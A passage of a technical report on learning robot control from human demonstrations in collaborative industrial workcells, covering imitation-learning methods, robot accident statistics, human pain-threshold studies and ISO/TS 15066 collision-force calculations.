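# Learning robot control from human demonstrations in close human-robot collaboration: injury risk, safety assurance and the limits of imitation in industry

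## Robots that learn from demonstrations and share space with workers

An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm with a gripper or tool at its end, which handles, welds or assembles parts in a factory. For decades, most of these arms worked behind fences and repeated motions that an engineer had programmed point by point. Both practices are now changing. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are industrial robots designed to touch people or share a workspace with them. The word "cobot" dates from 1996, as Haghighi, Cheraghi and colleagues recount in *A comprehensive review and bibliometric analysis on collaborative robotics for industry* (2025), and at first it meant a passive device that did not move itself. Engineers also increasingly train robots by imitation learning. A person performs the task, a computer records this demonstration, and a training algorithm fits a function, called a policy,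 that reproduces the behaviour. The policy turns what the robot senses into its next movement.

In a hypothetical workcell, a robot arm hands metal housings to a worker, who bolts them into a product. The arm has a moving mass of 20 kg, carries a 2 kg load and moves at 1 m/s. It completes two cycles a minute for 16 hours a day, or 1,920 handovers a day. Its policy makes ten decisions a second, or 576,000 a day, each setting a new target for the arm. Engineers trained the policy on 500 demonstrations. If each demonstration lasted one 30-second cycle and was recorded at ten steps a second, the training data contain 150,000 time steps. The robot makes that many decisions in the first four hours or so of its first day.

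### Why manufacturers want learned control

Conventional programming requires an understanding of control, motion planning and sensors. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi argue in *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026) that it also fails where conditions vary, because nobody can write out every situation in advance. A workshop that makes forty housings of one type and then sixty of another cannot spread the cost of programming over years of identical parts, as a car plant can. In *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* (2023), Heinold, Funk and colleagues list the production of many different products in small volumes among the manufacturing jobs that are candidates for robots.

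The other difficulty is contact. When a robot pushes a peg into a hole, the parts move freely, collide, and then stick or slide, and the equations that describe them change abruptly at each transition. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, add that controlling position can conflict with controlling force, because an arm made to hold an exact position against a stiff surface will press very hard. People do such tasks by feel, and a demonstration can capture some of that feel without anyone having to model it.

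A third attraction is less integration work, the labour of fitting a robot into a particular workplace. Migliaccio, in the thesis *Skill learning and task composition from human demonstrations for a collaborative manipulator* (2025), reports that learning from a few demonstrations reduces this work. The arm maker Universal Robots makes a similar claim in *Imitation learning is reshaping the training of physical AI for industrial environments*, though it sells a training rig for the purpose and gives no figure for the hours saved. Some of the labour moves to data collection, which is a skill operators have to learn. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, followed six operators who steered robots through a screen. They began at roughly 180 to 400 successful items per hour and needed five to seven weeks to reach 790 to 1,030.

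### Coexistence, cooperation and collaboration

Heinold and colleagues use a taxonomy with three levels to describe how people and robots share space. In coexistence, they meet briefly, as when a worker passes a transport robot in a corridor. In cooperation, they work towards one overall goal through separate tasks, as when a robot sorts parts that a worker later builds with. In collaboration, they also share immediate sub-goals and must coordinate their actions. The arm in the example collaborates with the worker because it puts the housings into the worker's hand, so both briefly hold the same part. If it set the housings down on a bench for the worker to pick up, that would be cooperation.

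The international standard ISO 10218-2:2025 describes three technical methods for such work:

- Hand-guided control: a person moves the robot directly while safety functions supervise it.
- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows or stops so that it never reaches a person while moving.
- Power and force limiting: contact may happen, but its force and pressure must stay below a limit for each region of the body.

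Haghighi and colleagues stress that people may share space with a cobot only if the assessed risks of the whole application are acceptable, so buying a cobot is not enough. A collaborative application includes the tool, the workpiece, the task and the workplace. A smooth, rounded arm can still cut a worker's fingers if it carries a housing with a sharp edge.

### Recording a demonstration

The most direct method is hand guiding, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. The demonstrator moves the arm through the task by hand while the robot logs its joint positions, tool pose and gripper commands. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, consider the method well suited to fixed arms and precise paths, but it is tiring and hard to use on robots built for heavy loads.

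In remote steering, or teleoperation, the operator controls the robot through a device. In a leader-follower rig, the operator moves one arm and a second arm mirrors it. Virtual-reality controllers and joysticks work with almost any robot, but they add some delay and reduce precision. Other rigs merge leader and follower, so the operator steers the working arm by a handle and feels the contact directly. Ye and colleagues point out that the operator's hand then appears in the camera images but is missing once the robot works alone. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets at work. At a handover station, the cameras also see the hand of the person receiving the part, so the policy would have to learn which hand matters from scenes that contain an extra one.

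Video of people is the cheapest source of demonstrations, and handheld grippers that log their own motion fall in the middle of the cost range. Neither method needs a robot, so the data don't include a robot's joint angles or motor commands. Engineers have to reconstruct the actions and fit them to a robot body with different proportions. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that simple copying from video fails for this reason and because a human hand looks nothing like a gripper.

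Whatever the method, the result is a table with one row per time step. In *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark built on real robots, each row holds three colour images of 640 by 480 pixels, eight numbers for the robot's state, eight for its action, a timestamp and some index numbers. The policy must produce the eight action numbers from about 2.8 million image values. *LeRobot* (2026), the paper on the open-source library whose format RADAR adopts, shows how to attach images from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier, which gives the policy some evidence of motion. *GR00T N1* (2025), which presents a model for humanoid robots, extends the same format with written instructions and named fields, such as the gripper state.

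Demonstration datasets don't have to include force readings, and many of the large ones that Ye and colleagues tabulate have none. A policy trained on a dataset without them, such as RADAR, gets no direct signal that the arm is pressing on an object or a person. PRISM is an exception. Its more than 5,000 recordings of remotely steered robots cover 25 industrial contact tasks, and each recording includes force and touch data.

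### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to turn this table into a policy is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning, the same kind of problem as labelling photographs. Each row supplies an observation o and the action a that the demonstrator took. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ, often millions of them or more, and training looks for the values that make its predictions match the recorded actions. With the quadratic loss, the most common choice according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the quantity to minimise over N rows is

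L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − π(oᵢ; θ)‖²

The loss measures only how closely the robot imitates the demonstrator. It has no term for injury, so it penalizes an error of 5 cm towards the worker's face exactly as much as an error of 5 cm away from it.

Minimising squared error also makes a policy average the demonstrations. Suppose the robot arm passes 10 cm to the left of the worker's forearm in half of the demonstrations and 10 cm to the right in the other half, in otherwise similar scenes. If the policy predicts a sideways offset of c cm from the forearm, its average loss is ½[(c + 10)² + (c − 10)²] = c² + 100. This is smallest at c = 0, a path straight through the forearm that no demonstrator took.

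Robots that learn from demonstrations also learn the faults in them. When the Maniformer team trained policies on recordings that contained needless detours, the policies kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. Missing information also harms performance. In a task where the right choice of arm depended on a target outside the recorded camera views, the policy picked the correct arm half of the time, no better than chance. When the operator actively searched for the target during the demonstrations, so that the cameras recorded it, the policy picked the correct arm 100% of the time.

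*ACT-JEPA* (2025) describes the usual training set as containing only successful episodes, so a robot trained on it learns little about recovering from mistakes. In 1988, Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN to steer a vehicle from camera images. He warned that such a network also needs examples of returning to the centre of the road, since small errors can compound until the vehicle reaches situations the demonstrator never encountered.

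### From movement primitives to vision-language-action models

Dynamic movement primitives, which go back to 2001, store a motion as a spring with a correction on top. For one joint with position x, scaled velocity u, start x₀ and goal g, Gutierrez and colleagues write

τ du/dt = α(β(g − x) − u) + (g − x₀) f(s), with τ dx/dt = u

The first term is a damped spring that pulls the joint towards the goal, and τ sets the duration. The function f, a weighted sum of bell curves, bends the path into the demonstrated shape, and a single demonstration is enough to fit its weights. Its input s fades to zero over the course of the motion, leaving only the spring. The motion therefore converges to its target even after a disturbance, a property that *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues, 2021) singles out. If the worker holds out a hand 20 cm further to the left,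 the engineer's software changes g and the arm still arrives. The guarantee covers only the arrival, so avoiding an elbow on the way requires an additional term in the equation.

Gaussian mixture models summarise several demonstrations by describing the recorded points as a sum of K bell-shaped clouds, p = Σₖ πₖ N(μₖ, Σₖ), where each cloud has weight πₖ, centre μₖ and spread Σₖ. *The Art of Imitation* (2024) gives this formula and the standard fitting procedure, expectation maximisation. To produce a movement, the software fixes the input, for instance the time since the start, and computes the expected output from the clouds. *Cleaning tasks knowledge transfer between heterogeneous robots* (2019) describes the result as an average path with its variability, which is greater where the demonstrators disagreed. Migliaccio tried behaviour cloning, movement primitives and Gaussian mixtures on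 one six-joint cobot taught by hand guiding. The mixtures were accurate on point-to-point motions, and the primitives were easier to redirect to a new goal.

Diffusion policies address the averaging problem. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) add random noise ε to a recorded sequence of actions A and train a network to predict that noise from the observation O. They minimise ‖ε − ε̂(O, A + ε, k; θ)‖², where the denoising step k sets the amount of noise. To generate actions, the trained policy starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a usable sequence remains. Different random starts can lead to the left-hand path or the right-hand one, so the policy no longer has to settle on the middle. It executes part of the sequence, then takes a new observation and plans again. Executing eight actions before replanning worked best on most of their tasks, since shorter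 sequences made the motion inconsistent and longer ones made the robot slow to react. Their UR5 arm, a common industrial cobot, received ten commands a second and learned to push a T-shaped block into place from 136 demonstrations. Three other real-world tasks took between 90 and 250, so the housing robot's figures are realistic. However, the housing robot's speed makes the interval between observations important, because eight actions last 0.8 seconds and an arm at 1 m/s can travel 80 cm in that time without taking a new image into account.

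Vision-language-action models are much larger and begin with general knowledge. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe them as policies that connect visual and linguistic knowledge to robot actions. They take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. Developers pretrain them on mixtures of sources, which may include web images and text, simulation and recordings from many robots. One public collection, Open X-Embodiment, has 2.4 million trajectories from 22 types of robot. A factory would then fine-tune such a model on its own demonstrations. The broad pretraining helps with unfamiliar objects and wording, but Gao and colleagues caution that being able to recognise a new cup does not make a robot able to grip it. Pretraining also does not overcome every ordinary fault. The Maniformer team fine-tuned one of these models, π0.5, and it failed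 in all 30 trials on a robot whose joint sensors had the wrong zero point.

### The policy and the safety functions

Each of these policies relies on a controller to drive the motors. In the cycle that Gao and colleagues describe, a model selects an action, the controller computes motor commands from that action and sensor feedback, and the motors move the arm. Engineers can therefore place protection outside the learned part. A safety function is a control function whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. One example is a monitored stop, which halts the arm when a scanner detects somebody too close and then checks that the arm stays still. The stop works without demonstrations or camera images of a housing. A safety filter acts closer to the policy. It compares each proposed action with a constraint, such as a maximum contact force. In the designs that Zhang and colleagues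 survey, the filter changes the action as little as possible to meet the constraint.

A success rate measures whether a robot completes its task, not whether it avoids hurting people. Most test protocols would record a success if the housing robot delivered the part but bruised a worker's knuckle on the way. If it froze halfway, it would fail the cycle but probably hurt nobody.

The policy still affects safety, though, because it determines how close the arm comes to the worker and how often the stop has to act. It also opens the gripper, and even a stop that halts the arm perfectly does not prevent an injury if the policy releases a 2 kg housing too early over a worker's foot.

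## What accident records show about injuries from robots

Accident records show how robots have hurt people, how badly, and during what kind of work. In the United States, the main evidence comes from a census of deaths with data up to 2017, a collection of severe injury reports up to 2022, and one state's compensation claims up to 2020. None of these sources has a field for whether the robot followed a program or a learned policy. Nearly all of the robots involved were probably programmed, because the data end before diffusion policies were introduced in 2023.

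### Deaths in the United States

The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries is a government programme that collects death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news articles and other documents on fatal injuries at work. It has no separate code for robots. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched the incident descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved.

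The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them (83%). In 32 cases (78%), the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. Layne describes these as striking incidents, but the injury codes suggest that crushing was more common than a simple blow. Of the 41 deaths, 25 were coded as people caught in or compressed by running machinery, and only five as people struck by an object. A person pinned between an arm and a fixture cannot recoil as they could from a blow in open space, and the arm may keep pushing. In the first US robot death, at a car plant in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept operating, and nobody found him for half an hour.

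At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of these cases, and 12 of those workers were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. Another worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools left behind after a repair, when the injection-moulding machine automatically started its next cycle.

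Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones. The increase may reflect fuller descriptions rather than more dangerous repair work, because the census allowed longer descriptions from 2011 and the later ones are more detailed in general. Layne treats all such shares as minimums. The total of 41 deaths is probably too low as well, since the search missed any case whose description lacked the chosen search terms. Deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen.

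### Severe injuries and compensation claims

US employers must report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration any work injury that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which uses this analysis to set its severity scale, lists pinching or pinning among the most frequent mechanisms with stationary robots.

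The reporting rule partly explains why amputations dominate. It covers every lost fingertip but not a broken finger that a clinic treats the same afternoon. Even so, Sanders and colleagues usefully conclude that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities. A scanner at ankle height beside the housing robot would detect the worker's legs but miss a finger between the housing and the gripper.

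Compensation claims include much milder injuries. The Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation insures about two-thirds of the state's workers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the bureau's claims for robot-related terms and had three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches. They confirmed 1,076 as robot-related. Of these, 917 (85%) were medical-only claims, meaning the worker missed at most seven days, and half of those cost $446 or less. The most common diagnoses were open wounds and bruises.

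The remaining claims, roughly 159 of them, accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million total cost. Six people with permanent total disability, who could never return to any work, accounted for about $4.1 million, or 49%. One fewer such claim would have cut the twenty-year total by about 8%, so the total is a poor guide to how dangerous the typical accident was.

The claims data are a poor guide to how hard robots hit people. Five falls produced almost all of the construction sector's $1.29 million in claims. About a fifth of all claims involved overexertion, such as a back strained while loading parts. The codes closest to the usual picture of a robot accident, for being struck by an object or caught in one, cover 445 claims, or 41%, and some of those objects may not have been robots.

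Claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology may have contributed. That is plausible, but they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. A shrinking factory workforce or a general decline in workplace injuries could have caused the same fall. The period also ended in 2020, when the pandemic closed many car plants for weeks.

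### The Ohio finding on collaboration

Suresh and colleagues classed 815 of the claims, or 75.7%, as collaborative, but their method can't show that cobots cause three-quarters of robot injuries.

The reviewers worked from descriptions of one to three sentences. They counted a case as collaborative if it involved an application such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection or welding, and those jobs make up much of what industrial robots do. A worker who loaded steel brackets into the fixture of a conventional welding robot in 2003 could therefore count as collaborating with it, even if the robot had no force limit and normally ran behind a fence. The reviewers classified only 34 claims as autonomous or automatic and left the other 227 undetermined.

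Purpose-built cobots were also rare for much of the period. Universal Robots sold its first arm in 2008. Ohio's manufacturers had 68 robot-related claims in 2001 and 23 in 2020, when cobots were widely available.

The descriptions revealed little about the workspace. The study's reviewers could establish that the robot was uncaged in only 336 claims and that it had power in 522. Of the 815 collaborative claims, at least 479 therefore involved a robot that was caged or whose caging was unknown, and at least 293 involved a robot that had no power or whose power status was unknown.

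The figure suggests only that most of the injured people were doing a job that involved the robot, rather than walking past it. It doesn't show whether cobots are safer or more dangerous than fenced robots. Layne, who looked at deaths over a similar period, judged that most involved traditional industrial robots.

### German and Korean figures

In Germany, employers must report accidents that keep a worker off the job for more than three days. DGUV's *Industrieroboter* (2015), a guide from the umbrella body of the country's statutory accident insurers, charts such accidents at robot systems for 2005 to 2012. The yearly counts range from 138 to 377 and total 2,210. The guide also shows 59 severe accidents, which led to a death or an accident pension, for instance after the loss of a limb. Accidents fell overall while installed robot systems rose from 126,000 to 161,988. However, the counts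 include accidents at automatic machines and transfer lines, such as simple gantries with one or two axes.

Universal Robots' *Improvements in Robot Application Safety* gives later DGUV figures, supplied by Matthias Umbreit, a retired safety expert. The company has an interest in the result. In 2018, industrial robots were involved in 169 of 35,732 reportable accidents with stationary machinery, or less than 0.5%. In 2020, there were 0.00043 accidents per robot in use, or one accident in about 2,300 years of operation. The company calculates that a forklift is 186 times as risky, but it compares an American estimate for forklifts with German data for robots. A forklift also usually has a driver on board, whereas a fenced robot can run all day with nobody near it.

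According to Umbreit's slides for a 2021 talk, *Industrierobotik*, more than three-quarters of the accidents at industrial robot systems between 2010 and 2018 happened while somebody was clearing a fault. For stationary machines in general, DGUV's accident statistics for 2024 list corrective maintenance as the activity in only 999 of 23,561 accidents, or 4%. The two sources may classify activities differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A saw operator stands beside the saw during normal work, but a fence keeps people away from a conventional robot until something goes wrong, so most of the opportunities for the robot to injure someone come during repairs. At a handover station, the worker is within the robot's reach during normal production too.

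South Korean records point to the same mechanisms as the American ones. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examines the causes of 369 accidents in which robots injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. According to a summary by the industrial supplier MSC Direct, robot parts trapped the worker in over half of the cases, and about a third were impacts. The study links most of the impacts to workers' "irresponsible approaches" or to the robot's sudden start-up. Both explanations often fit the same accident, because approaching a motionless robot seems irresponsible mainly in hindsight, once the robot has moved.

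### Exposure, minor contacts and missing details

To measure the danger of working beside a robot, we would need to divide injuries by the hours that people spend within its reach, but none of these datasets contains those hours. The German rate per robot is a weak substitute because it is an average for all robots and does not account for how long people are near each one. Suppose that the average robot in Germany has somebody within reach for ten minutes a day, while the housing robot has a worker beside it for 16 hours. The housing robot's exposure is then 96 times as high. If risk grew in proportion, its yearly chance of a reportable accident would be about 4% instead of 0.043%, or one accident in 24 years. The ten minutes are only an assumption, and a fenced robot usually moves faster and with more force than a cobot, so the true figure could be much lower.

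Many injuries also never enter the records. Suresh and colleagues note that some workers don't file a claim because they fear retaliation, would lose work time or don't understand the compensation system. Most very large employers in Ohio insure themselves, so their accidents aren't in the data. That may help explain why the claims for 2001 to 2020 include only one death, while Layne counted six robot-related deaths in Ohio from 1992 to 2017. The different years also account for some of the gap.

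The lightest contacts are the most likely to be missing from accident records. If the housing robot bumped the worker's hand in one of every 1,000 handovers, that would make about two bumps a day, or roughly 480 in a year of 250 working days. No insurer or regulator would hear of them unless one caused an injury that needed treatment or time off. Yet a series of small bumps could be the first sign that the policy misjudges where the hand is, and that pattern could be found only in the factory's own logs.

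Even when accidents are recorded, the records often lack necessary detail. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, point out that US injury data have no standard codes for robots and say little about how each incident happened. Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports should include the robot's model number. The model number would not be enough for learned control, because the same arm can run a fixed program one week and a learned policy the next, and engineers may retrain the policy. An investigator would also need the policy version, and the camera images and commands from the seconds before the accident.

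### Unexpected motion, clamping and people within reach

Three patterns in the records don't depend on how engineers produced the robot's movements. One is motion that the injured person did not expect. DGUV's guide lists sudden changes of position and speed, and robots that start after waiting motionless, among the special hazards of robot systems. Schoonover and colleagues describe a fatal example from 2015. A driverless forklift in a warehouse stopped because its sensors had detected an obstruction, probably a piece of plastic stuck to its forks. Investigators believe that a worker bent down under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view, and pulled the plastic away. The forklift then resumed automatically and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstacle.

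A learned policy could reproduce this sequence without any rule that tells it to resume. Suppose a housing snags on the edge of its bin and the robot pauses because the images no longer resemble its demonstrations. The worker reaches in and frees the part. The images now resemble the demonstrations again, and the policy's next decision, a tenth of a second later, may send the arm forward. The worker's experience also offers less protection than it would with a fixed program, which repeats the same path and pauses in the same places, because a diffusion policy can choose a different path in nearly the same scene. One remedy outside the policy is the requirement in Umbreit's slides that a protective device be reset deliberately, at a button that nobody can reach from inside the danger zone and that gives a clear view of it.

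Clamping is the second pattern. It accounts for most of the deaths in the American census and over half of the Korean accidents, and it is consistent with the finger amputations in the OSHA reports. These records are reason enough to check where a hand could be trapped, although how much force it can tolerate has to be measured in the laboratory. In the housing cell, the worker's fingers could be trapped between the part and either the gripper or the product the worker is building. A policy trained without force data would have to detect trapped fingers from the camera images, in which the housing may hide them.

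In the third pattern, people are within the robot's reach during set-up and repair. Learned control could increase or reduce this exposure. Recording demonstrations keeps a person close to a powered arm for many hours, and remote steering is also hazardous. Schoonover and colleagues report a case in which the operator of a remote-controlled demolition robot bumped the controller against the machine, which moved and pinned him against a wall. Temporary workers may face additional risk because they often know the workplace less well and have less training. Ohio's records include 98 robot-related claims from temporary agency staff in manufacturing.

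During production, a policy's success rate is also a rough measure of workers' exposure to the robot, because they have to make repairs when it fails. If one in 200 handovers ended in a jam or a dropped part, somebody would have to step in almost ten times a day, compared with about once a day at one in 2,000. A policy that learned to free a snagged housing by itself would avoid some of these repairs.

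## Laboratory measurements of robot collisions with people

Accident records show that robots often injure people by trapping them, but the records rarely include the speed or force of the contact. Those measurements come from laboratories, where researchers press or strike volunteers until it begins to hurt. Engineers then calculate how fast a robot may move without exceeding the force at which pain began. The resulting limits appeared in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, and apply to power and force limiting, the mode in which the robot may touch people. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of the limits, ISO 10218-2:2025 adopted them unchanged.

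### The Mainz pain measurements

In a project that ended in 2014, researchers at the University of Mainz measured the point at which pressure starts to hurt. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that they tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 40 metal workers, at 29 points on the body. An algometer pushed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the skin with steadily rising force, while a film on the plunger recorded the pressure. The volunteers pressed a button when they reached their pain threshold, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

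The median pain threshold was 15 newtons (N) at the chewing muscle, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg object, and 58 N at the tip of the index finger on the weaker hand. At that fingertip, a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 N or less, and another tenth only at 102 N or more. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. The tests caused 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concluded that pain thresholds are a safe limit on clamping force for healthy people, but cautioned against applying them to people who are ill.

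The ISO specification sets the limit at the third quartile of such data, the value below which three-quarters of the thresholds lie. If a robot pressed exactly at the limit, about three in four volunteers would already have reported slight pain.

Only the pressure limits for clamping by small, hard surfaces came from the Mainz data. The limits for impacts and for blunt surfaces, including the 140 N limit for sustained force on a hand, came from a survey of older literature. Behrens, Pliske, Umbreit and colleagues (2022) call these limits preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

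### Why brief contacts have a higher limit

Researchers at the Fraunhofer IFF, an applied research institute in Magdeburg, tested 112 people at 28 body points between 2015 and 2019 to replace the preliminary values. They used the same type of algometer for clamping and a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg for impacts. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds so that they could not tense their muscles before a blow. The operator released the pendulum from a slightly greater height each time until the volunteer said "stop" (Behrens and Pliske, 2019, *Human-Robot Collaboration*). The researchers took the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one as the threshold. They left out the neck muscle because pressure on the nerves there could make a person faint.

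At every point tested, it took more force to cause pain in a brief impact than in slow clamping. The ISO specification allows for this difference by doubling the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the face and skull. The table compares the Fraunhofer thresholds for blunt contact with the ISO limits for sustained contact, as listed in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022).

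| Body point | Clamping, Behrens and Pliske (N) | Impact, Behrens and Pliske (N) | Ratio | ISO sustained limit (N) | ISO brief limit (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the weaker hand | 140 | 250 | 1.8 | 140 | 280 |
| Back of the stronger hand | 150 | 320 | 2.1 | 140 | 280 |
| Index fingertip, stronger hand | 170 | 450 | 2.6 | 140 | 280 |
| Thigh muscle | 160 | 220 | 1.4 | 220 | 440 |
| Abdominal muscle | 60 | 80 | 1.3 | 110 | 220 |
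| Temple | 70 | 80 | 1.1 | 130 | 130 |

Doubling is a reasonable approximation for the hand, where both ISO limits are close to the measured thresholds, but a poor one for the abdomen, where the ISO limit for a brief contact is almost three times the Fraunhofer value.

The two German groups also disagree about pressure. For the palm of the stronger hand, the Mainz data give a sustained limit of 260 N/cm², but a Fraunhofer control group of 11 people, tested with the same kind of plunger, gave 70 N/cm². The forces in the two studies were much closer, which suggests that the discrepancy comes from how the teams measured or processed pressure. The film did not cover the plunger's rounded edges, so both teams had to estimate the missing values. Behrens and Pliske doubt that the Mainz values represent real pain thresholds and note that a Korean study from 2019 reported values closer to their own.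 Eleven people are too few to settle this, but if Behrens and Pliske are right, some of the pressure limits now in the standard are several times too high.

### Pain or injury as the limit

Pain is an indirect and subjective measure of harm. Researchers chose it partly because they cannot deliberately injure volunteers to find out where injury begins. Zanella and colleagues point out that existing injury data come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which provide little information about mild injuries in living people. Pain onset is also the lowest threshold above discomfort that researchers can measure, so a robot that stays below it should not cause even the slight injuries that the ISO specification forbids.

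Limits set at the onset of pain make robots work more slowly. Early studies suggest that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force that causes pain, and Behrens and colleagues think the field should discuss whether future standards could include these higher levels. Han and colleagues slowly clamped 40 healthy men in their twenties at 29 points on the body and recorded the force at which pain began and the most force each man could bear. At the back of the stronger hand, the third quartile was 87 N for the onset of pain and 437 N for the bearable maximum. Few of the men had bruises afterwards, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. Han and colleagues conclude that limits based on bearable pain could raise productivity with relatively little added risk.

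That conclusion is too broad for a factory. The men were young and healthy, and they could stop the test as the force slowly rose. A worker struck on the knuckle by a robot has no chance to stop the force. Researchers at the same university later studied impacts but excluded the hand because its protruding bones could fracture. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports their tests on the shoulder muscle and thigh of 37 men, using a pendulum of about 13 kg moving at up to 2 m/s. A wedge with a 5 mm edge radius caused pain at lower forces than a cylinder with a 40 mm radius. A single force limit for each body part therefore cannot suit every robot surface.

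Researchers disagree on what the present force limits represent. The report of the 2024 trial describes them as injury thresholds, whereas Behrens and colleagues say the specification prohibits stress beyond the onset of pain. Which description the data support depends on the body part. The hand limit is close to the Fraunhofer pain threshold for the hand, but the thigh limit is well above the one for the thigh.

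### A collision as two masses and a spring

To convert a force limit in newtons into a speed limit for the robot, ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_r and moves at speed v. The body part has mass m_h and is at rest, and its soft tissue acts as a spring of stiffness k. Zanella and colleagues derive the force in three steps.

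First, the robot slows down and the hand speeds up until both move at the same speed, v*. The spring is then at its shortest and the force at its peak. Because momentum is conserved,

m_r v = (m_r + m_h) v*, so v* = m_r v / (m_r + m_h)

Second, the two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is

½ m_r v² − ½ (m_r + m_h) v*² = ½ μ v², where μ = (1/m_r + 1/m_h)⁻¹

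The quantity μ, called the reduced mass, is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.

Third, the missing energy is in the compressed tissue. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, and setting this equal to ½ μ v² gives

F = v √(μk)

The specification's formula for estimating the robot's effective mass is m_r = M/2 + m_L, where M is the total mass of its moving parts and m_L is the mass of the load. For the housing robot, that is 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg. For a hand, the specification gives an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m.

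If the worker's hand is free to recoil, μ = (1/12 + 1/0.6)⁻¹ = 0.571 kg. At 1 m/s, the peak force is √(0.571 × 75,000), or about 207 N. If the hand is trapped against the product, it cannot move away, which is equivalent to giving it infinite mass. The reduced mass is then the full 12 kg and the force is √(12 × 75,000), or about 949 N. The same arm at the same speed therefore hits a trapped hand 4.6 times as hard. Dividing each ISO limit by these forces gives the permitted speeds:

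| Worker's hand | Peak force at 1 m/s | Speed for the brief limit, 280 N | Speed for the sustained limit, 140 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil | 207 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| Trapped | 949 N | 0.30 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

At its normal speed of 1 m/s, the housing robot meets the limit for a free hand but exceeds the short-term limit for a trapped hand more than threefold.

The housing policy makes a decision only every 100 milliseconds, so it could not react in time to reduce the first peak in force. In this model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact for the free hand and 20 for the trapped one, which is a quarter of the spring's natural oscillation. In the 2024 trial, the average time to the peak was between 28 and 41 milliseconds, on softer muscle.

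The 949 N figure is a rough estimate because it treats the hand as a linear spring, which would compress by 949/75 = 12.7 mm. Tissue stiffens as it compresses, so this model is less reliable at such depths. In the Fraunhofer impact tests with the small, hard plunger, the backs of volunteers' hands had compressed by only about 6 mm when pain began. The permitted speeds are less affected, since 280 N corresponds to a compression of 3.7 mm.

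### Four robots and two definitions of contact

ISO/TS 15066 has no clear category for a contact in which the robot pins a worker's hand against the product, detects the contact and backs away after a fifth of a second. The hand cannot recoil, but the contact is brief. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022, *ISO/TS 15066*) found that the specification first defines quasi-static contact by whether the body part is trapped, and later adds that the force must last for an extended time. It likewise defines transient contact by both a free body part and a short duration. An engineer could therefore use either the quasi-static or the transient limit for the pinned hand, and either mass.

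Kirschner and colleagues applied the different interpretations to four commercial cobots to find out how much the choice between them matters. They calculated the speed at which each robot should produce 280 N on a hand, then drove the robots into a fixed device that measures collision forces. They tested two contact points, one close to the robot's base and one 10 to 20 cm further out.

| Robot | Calculated mass (kg) | Permitted speed, free hand (m/s) | Permitted speed, trapped hand (m/s) | Force at the trapped-hand speed, close in (N) | Force at the trapped-hand speed, further out (N) |
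|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 10.9 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 5.5 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.8 | 1.27 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
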